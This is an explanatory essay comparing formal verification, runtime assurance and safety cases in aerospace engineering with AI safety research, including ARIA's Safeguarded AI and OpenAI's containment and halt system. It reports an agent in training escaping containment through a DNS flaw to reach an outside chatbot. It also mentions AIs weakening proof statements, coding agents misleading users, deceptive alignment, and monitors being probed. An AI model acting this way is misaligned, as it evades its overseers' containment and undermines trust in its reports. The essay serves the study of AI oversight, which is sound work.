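*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal to extend such guarantees to an AI system's effects on the world. It calls for three components. A *world model* is an environment model covering everything relevant to safety that the AI might affect. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

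This closely follows the one-line theorem that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave in 2015. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of breaking the specification. The world model can also be inexact, but where possible it should err toward including more outcomes than can really happen, much as some runtime assurance designs allow for a range of disturbances.

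Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could show that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

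Dickson also argued that a proof about whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating the human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and researchers lack the detailed measurements needed to start a simulation of the whole body. Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models, at least until it was too late to matter. Even a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer wouldn't establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

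Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can include probabilities. That corrects Dickson's description, but a probability calculated from a wrong model is also wrong. Another reader made the better point that the proponents had narrower guarantees in mind, such as a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could build one that checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences, without simulating people, but it wouldn't block a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

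The proponents' longer reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, presents the approach as a way to use AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. Both are also missing when a coding agent misleads its user. The commenter suggested that the proposal might mean using such systems only for tasks with formally checkable answers, and asked how much economically valuable work that would cover.

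The guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring an AI in use can detect when the world stops matching that model. Another critic nevertheless thought that monitoring would be pointless if the AI's developers really had a guarantee. Zac Hatfield-Dodds took a more moderate position in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which supported using AI to write verified software but denied that this could replace other AI safety work.

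### The UK program changes direction

Dalrymple had a chance to try the proposal as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a program run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The program started in mid-2024 with the connected aims of showing that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees and building agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable "gatekeepers."

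ARIA has since changed the plan for both. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped the program's machine learning research, shortly before it was due to choose a team, because AI models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary skills to arrive soon without special funding. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the program would focus on making society more resilient.

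The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann and Dalrymple both cite HACMS to show that the approach can work. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall to protect internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA has announced £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, for eight projects to test whether AI can help write proofs for software and hardware in production. The projects range from code on Android devices to the containment of AI agents.

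The May plan also includes runtime assurance. For some physical systems, Ammann describes a design in which developers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a whole. Another monitor would check whether new observations still fit the mathematical model of the environment. The program is due to end in late 2027.

These changes make the program more practical but narrower. Engineers can write down a specification for a firewall, and a verified firewall would be useful against attacks by people or AI systems. Proving the firewall correct wouldn't show that the AI that wrote it is safe to use for anything else.

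### What cheap proofs change

The effort of writing proofs used to be a major obstacle, as the developers of seL4 found. In February 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, remarks in his slides *Lean* (2026) that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

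When proofs take little work to produce, developers have less reason to follow the advice that came out of HACMS, which was to verify only a few critical parts of a system. They can also repeat a proof after each change to the software. As in Schumann's work at NASA, nobody has to trust the program that writes the proof.

The specification is a different matter. Compression has an unusually short one, whose main requirement fits on a line:

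decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*, for every file *x*

Even this formula is incomplete, since a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. An engineer can spot the gap because the formula is short, but rules for a coding agent's conduct could run to many pages, where a gap is much harder to see. Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions," which people will have to audit carefully.

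Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This advantage holds as long as someone else controls the statement to be proved, since an AI that can edit the statement can replace it with a weaker one that is easier to prove.

AI can also help write the specification. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates written policies, an agent's instructions and descriptions of its tools into formal rules. On a set of medical tasks, its rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier handwritten rules. But even a perfect translation can't include a rule that nobody thought to put in the policy.

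The environment model depends on measurements, which proofs can't replace. Engineers have to test how hard a damaged aircraft can pull up, and researchers have to study how people interpret an agent's reports. AI may speed up this work, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't show that the measurements are right.

### Safety cases and a central halt

When no proof covers a whole system, engineers can combine proofs, tests and other evidence in a safety case. Rushby recommended this for adaptive flight controllers in 2009. He and Robin Bloomfield later wrote "Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong," which applies initial lessons from the engineering of critical systems to *frontier AI*, the most capable models of the day.

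Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), sets a demanding standard for such arguments. Each step should be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and the case should explicitly address counterclaims. "The agent passed a thousand tests, so it won't leak our code" doesn't meet this standard. A deductive version would be "The agent can leak code only over the internet, and it has no internet connection, so it can't leak our code." This logic is valid, so reviewers can concentrate on whether both premises are true. An obvious counterclaim is that the engineers have overlooked a connection.

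OpenAI found such a connection on September 20, 2026. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an agent in training used a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

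Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft manufacturer also has to convince an outside authority, whereas OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee its decisions.

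In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment methods can yet prevent harm on their own.

OpenAI has also built a central shutdown system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 reports that it acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if researchers haven't put a stop function in their programs. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops. Control Room therefore has some of the features runtime assurance requires, including a simple backup action and a switch separate from the untrusted software. But OpenAI hasn't published a recovery region,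 the set of situations in which stopping the model is enough to prevent harm.

A fast switch also helps only after a person or an automated system triggers it. In the September incident, most of the delay came after a person had begun the review. OpenAI's monitoring system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Even so, 35 seconds is a long time for software that can send an email in less than one second. Containment therefore has to prevent the first harmful action, because the halt can only limit what follows.

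Stopping is also a less reliable backup once an agent is doing real work. A training run can usually stop without hurting anyone, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a company's database may leave the database unusable.

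## How separate the two fields became, and why

OpenAI's safety cases and its central halt resemble older practice in aerospace, but that doesn't show that anyone had read the aerospace literature. Counting how often alignment papers cite adaptive control, Simplex, runtime assurance or Gordon's work would test this directly. The main studies of the AI safety community measured other things, such as shared vocabulary and co-authorship.

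### Studies of the AI safety community

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, come closest. On November 1, 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe," "robust" or "align." They also traced citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2015 priorities by Russell and colleagues. Screening left 383 papers.

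Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. One concerns safe reinforcement learning and uses many terms a control engineer would know, such as stability, convergence, constraints and uncertain environments. About a tenth of the 383 papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs, and some of those used Lyapunov functions. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of traditional safety engineering.

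Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map shows that the two fields have similar concerns, but not that one learned from the other. It also leaves out much of both fields. They excluded papers whose contributions applied only to one very particular domain, which would rule out a lot of flight-control research. They also excluded LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where many alignment researchers publish.

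Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration among researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five steps of co-authorship connected only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

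Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but just over half of the authors in their network had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Their study also provides little evidence about safety engineering, because it counts verification as part of AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of their papers using narrower definitions. Of the 1,882 papers they had labeled as safety, it put 27 percent under safety and 31 percent under reliability, which includes robustness and verification. Most of the rest went under general machine learning. The original study could therefore count both a paper on proving properties of neural networks and a paper on deceptive AI as safety, so it can't reveal a gap between their authors.

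*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how one community in AI safety sustains itself. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and on the study of threats to human survival. The researchers analyzed the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, but chose not to examine neighboring communities in depth. The study helps explain how alignment researchers could work without meeting safety engineers, but it doesn't measure how often they met.

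*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship among 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. Universities were at the center of the network, and the leading AI companies were more inward-looking. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, so the map would leave out engineers whom practitioners don't read. They considered analyzing citations but couldn't find a convincing method, partly because it is often unclear what a citation means, as with the reference to Spears in the 2015 priorities.

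The most direct testimony comes from a forum post, *The gap between Systems Safety Engineering and AI Safety*, by a systems safety engineer who also campaigns about existential risk from AI. The engineer writes that, as far as they know, AI safety makes no meaningful use of methods common in defense, aerospace and nuclear power, and that AI organizations had been seriously skeptical that the methods applied to them. This is one person's experience, and the work on safety cases is at least a partial exception.

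### What recent documents borrowed

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how safety cases reached frontier AI researchers. It identifies two early papers from 2024, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and by Marie Buhl and colleagues. Both justify the method by its long use in safety-critical industries. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, used both papers to define safety cases.

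*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) also cites a proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby to have simpler systems oversee AI, which is close to the principle of Simplex. Two recent engineering papers use Simplex itself. *GURU* (2026) applies it to teams of learned agents, with a rules engine that determines when a validated algorithm should take over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes it the basis for supervising physical systems that contain large general-purpose models.

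| Document | Field | What it took from safety engineering | Where it found the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Frontier AI | Safety cases | A 2016 paper on their use in six British industries |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | Frontier AI | Safety cases | A British defense standard and studies of several industries |
| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | Frontier AI | Safety cases; simpler systems that oversee AI | Earlier frontier AI papers; Bloomfield and Rushby |
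| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Frontier AI | Safety cases | Clymer and colleagues; Buhl and colleagues |
| *GURU*, 2026 | Engineering | Simplex and runtime assurance | Sha's 2001 article; a 2020 paper by Schierman and colleagues |
| *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026 | Engineering | Simplex | Research on Simplex and its extensions |

The sample is small and mostly consists of papers about a method that came from engineering, so it can't show how often alignment research in general cites control theory. In these papers, the frontier AI researchers mainly borrowed a way of arguing that a system is safe, and the engineers borrowed a way of controlling it.

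### Ideas that arrived indirectly

Engineering ideas may also have reached alignment research through safe reinforcement learning. Perkins and Barto's 2002 work with Lyapunov functions is an early link. *Concrete Problems* later made safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without causing serious harm, one of its five topics.

A common approach in this research is the *constrained Markov decision process*. The learner looks for behavior that achieves the highest expected reward while satisfying

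expected total cost ≤ *d*

The designer chooses what counts as a cost and sets the limit *d*. If each crash has a cost of 1 and *d* is 0.01 per run, a learner that crashes ten times in a thousand runs is within the limit. A recovery region is stricter because it rules out any crash as long as its assumptions hold. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found research that enforces hard constraints, which is closer to runtime assurance.

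One paper observes that earlier work on training safer agents mainly addressed technical problems in reinforcement learning, while recent work also tries to align a machine's rewards with human goals. This is good evidence that methods close to control theory reached alignment research, but weaker evidence that those methods came from the defense programs, because reinforcement learning and control theory both grew partly out of the mathematics of optimal control in the 1950s.

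*System safety* treats accidents as the result of interactions among machines, people and organizations, not just of broken parts. Roel Dobbe applied its lessons to AI in "System Safety and Artificial Intelligence" (2022), and Kush Varshney wrote "Engineering Safety in Machine Learning" (2016). Both were informal reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which shows contact between the fields, but we can't tell from the list of reviewers whose advice was used. System safety is also more useful for managing a dangerous technology than for proving that a learning controller is stable.

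Other ideas may have been independent reinventions. *AI control*, which Roytburg and Miller list among the approaches that emerged from *Concrete Problems*, is the study of how developers can prevent harm from a model that may be working against them. In a typical design, a weaker, trusted model checks the output of a stronger, untrusted one. Simplex has the same division between trusted and untrusted parts, but computer security has long dealt with untrusted software too, so the similarity doesn't show that the idea came from Simplex. The threat is also different, because Sha was mainly concerned with faulty controllers, not ones that might look for weaknesses in the monitor.

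### What an earlier reading would have saved

Safety cases are the clearest example of an idea that alignment researchers adopted without much of the experience behind it. British nuclear engineers formally introduced them in 1965, and other industries followed. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when development begins and revise it until the system is retired. By contrast, Feakins and colleagues found that papers on safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release.

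They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine before it enters service, for example by checking whether it withstands bird strikes. But they trust it mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the tests are only one step in the argument. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would include what developers removed from the training data and why they chose a particular architecture. Researchers could have raised these questions in the first papers in 2024 if they had read the older literature more closely.

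Clymer and colleagues also suggested that reviewers consider a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. The 2025 International AI Safety Report cited this recommendation. According to Feakins and colleagues, risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence had already reviewed and rejected them. Risk cases could still be a good idea for AI, where a company with a product to sell may need someone to argue against its case. But anyone proposing them should have answered the earlier objections.

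Safety engineers also had an older debate about safety cases that exist only on paper. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official 2009 review concluded that work on the aircraft's safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that companies should report evidence about risks instead of writing safety cases, because he thought safety cases would encourage bad reasoning. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers had been discussing this danger for years. They respond to it by collecting evidence about hazards throughout development, so that the safety case reflects work already done.

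Goemans and colleagues are more doubtful about how much the older literature can help. They write that it provides a basic method but "does not necessarily transfer well" to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues criticize the same paper for a diagram that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Both criticisms are reasonable. Reading the older literature sooner could have prevented mistakes about structure and timing, and perhaps saved the two years between the first papers and this critique. It wouldn't have provided a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities or intentions. Even in their own example safety case, Feakins and colleagues treat deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, as a less clearly defined hazard.

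### Why the fields stayed apart

The best-supported explanation for the separation is that alignment researchers had a harder specification problem. People in both fields gave this reason in 2014, when MIRI was choosing what to work on.

Engineers had to work out their specifications, although a common version of this explanation claims they simply received them. Honeywell's study for the FAA identified requirements as the main problem for adaptive software. The systems safety engineer describes treating an autonomous system as a "brilliant but recalcitrant child" that follows instructions literally and looks for gaps in them, and considers specification gaming in AI the same failure. But a flight-control team can usually revise its requirements until they set limits on measurable quantities such as height or speed, as the designers of Auto GCAS did, while alignment researchers don't know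 what to measure for honesty.

The lack of an environment model is almost as well supported. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), two specialists in critical systems argue that a system needs an accurate model of its world before anyone can assure its behavior. They think engineers can't assure that accuracy when machine learning builds the model from sensor data. This problem affects self-driving cars as well as language models.

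André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who develops software for proving that vehicles are safe, starts from a mathematical model of how the vehicle and its controller behave. In *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018), Platzer describes a car following another driver, who might be looking for a parking spot, hurrying somewhere or about to change lanes. He planned to give the car behind several models and have it act on those that best explained what it observed. An engineer can list a few plausible intentions for a driver, but a language model's users can have almost any purpose.

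This explains why alignment researchers made little use of proofs about physical behavior, but not why they were slow to study safety cases, which can include many kinds of evidence. The explanation also applies less to coding agents, because engineers can model much of what happens to files and money. The evidence is mostly about technical obstacles, but early alignment researchers more often gave other reasons for their choices.

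The third reason is that the two fields had separate funding, venues and social circles. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has awarded more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Many AI safety researchers share offices, friends and online forums. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning conferences, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

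This separation may have affected work on safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that none of the alignment safety case papers they cite had been formally peer reviewed. A reviewer from safety engineering might have recognized the problem with risk cases before the recommendation reached an international report.

But the two groups always kept some contact. The Future of Life Institute published the interview with Platzer in 2018. Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had both worked on verification for aircraft. Barrett helped create Reluplex, and Seshia was on the Berkeley team that tested Boeing's taxiing network. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Bloomfield and Rushby presented *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) at a conference that the UK's AI Safety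 Institute held in Berkeley. Moving in separate circles probably slowed the exchange of ideas, but the separation may also be a result of the fields working on different problems, since people tend to attend conferences about what they already work on.

Written evidence clearly shows that MIRI chose to work on problems few others were studying in 2014, but it covers only one small organization. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for setting formal verification aside. More recent newcomers have often joined areas where others were already working. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a major training program for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Many trainees went into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network works internally, and some language researchers complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods.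 A preference for neglected problems helps explain MIRI's decision but not what a much larger field did later.

The engineers' own caution may also have left alignment research little to borrow, though this is harder to show. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which it considers infeasible for machine learning. It therefore recommends trusting the AI as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) objects that attention is shifting from using AI safely to making AI itself safe, the opposite of what it recommends. Advice to avoid depending on a model would be of little help to a researcher trying to give that model good goals.

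Still, alignment researchers could have borrowed the useful idea of guarding an untrusted component. Aviation authorities prefer frozen software, but the engineering remains relevant to alignment because most language models are frozen in use. The FAA and EASA guidance favoring frozen systems also can't explain the early choices, because it came out in 2024, ten years after MIRI had listed Gordon's reverification as a method worth extending.

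Restricted access is the least supported explanation for the separation, because much of the central material was easy to obtain. Gordon published *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* in a journal that is free online, and NASA posts many of its technical reports and slides. By 2014, MIRI's staff had found enough of this literature to interview the people who wrote it. Publishers charge for many aerospace papers, however, and the Defense Department limits the distribution of some reports, which may have discouraged casual readers.
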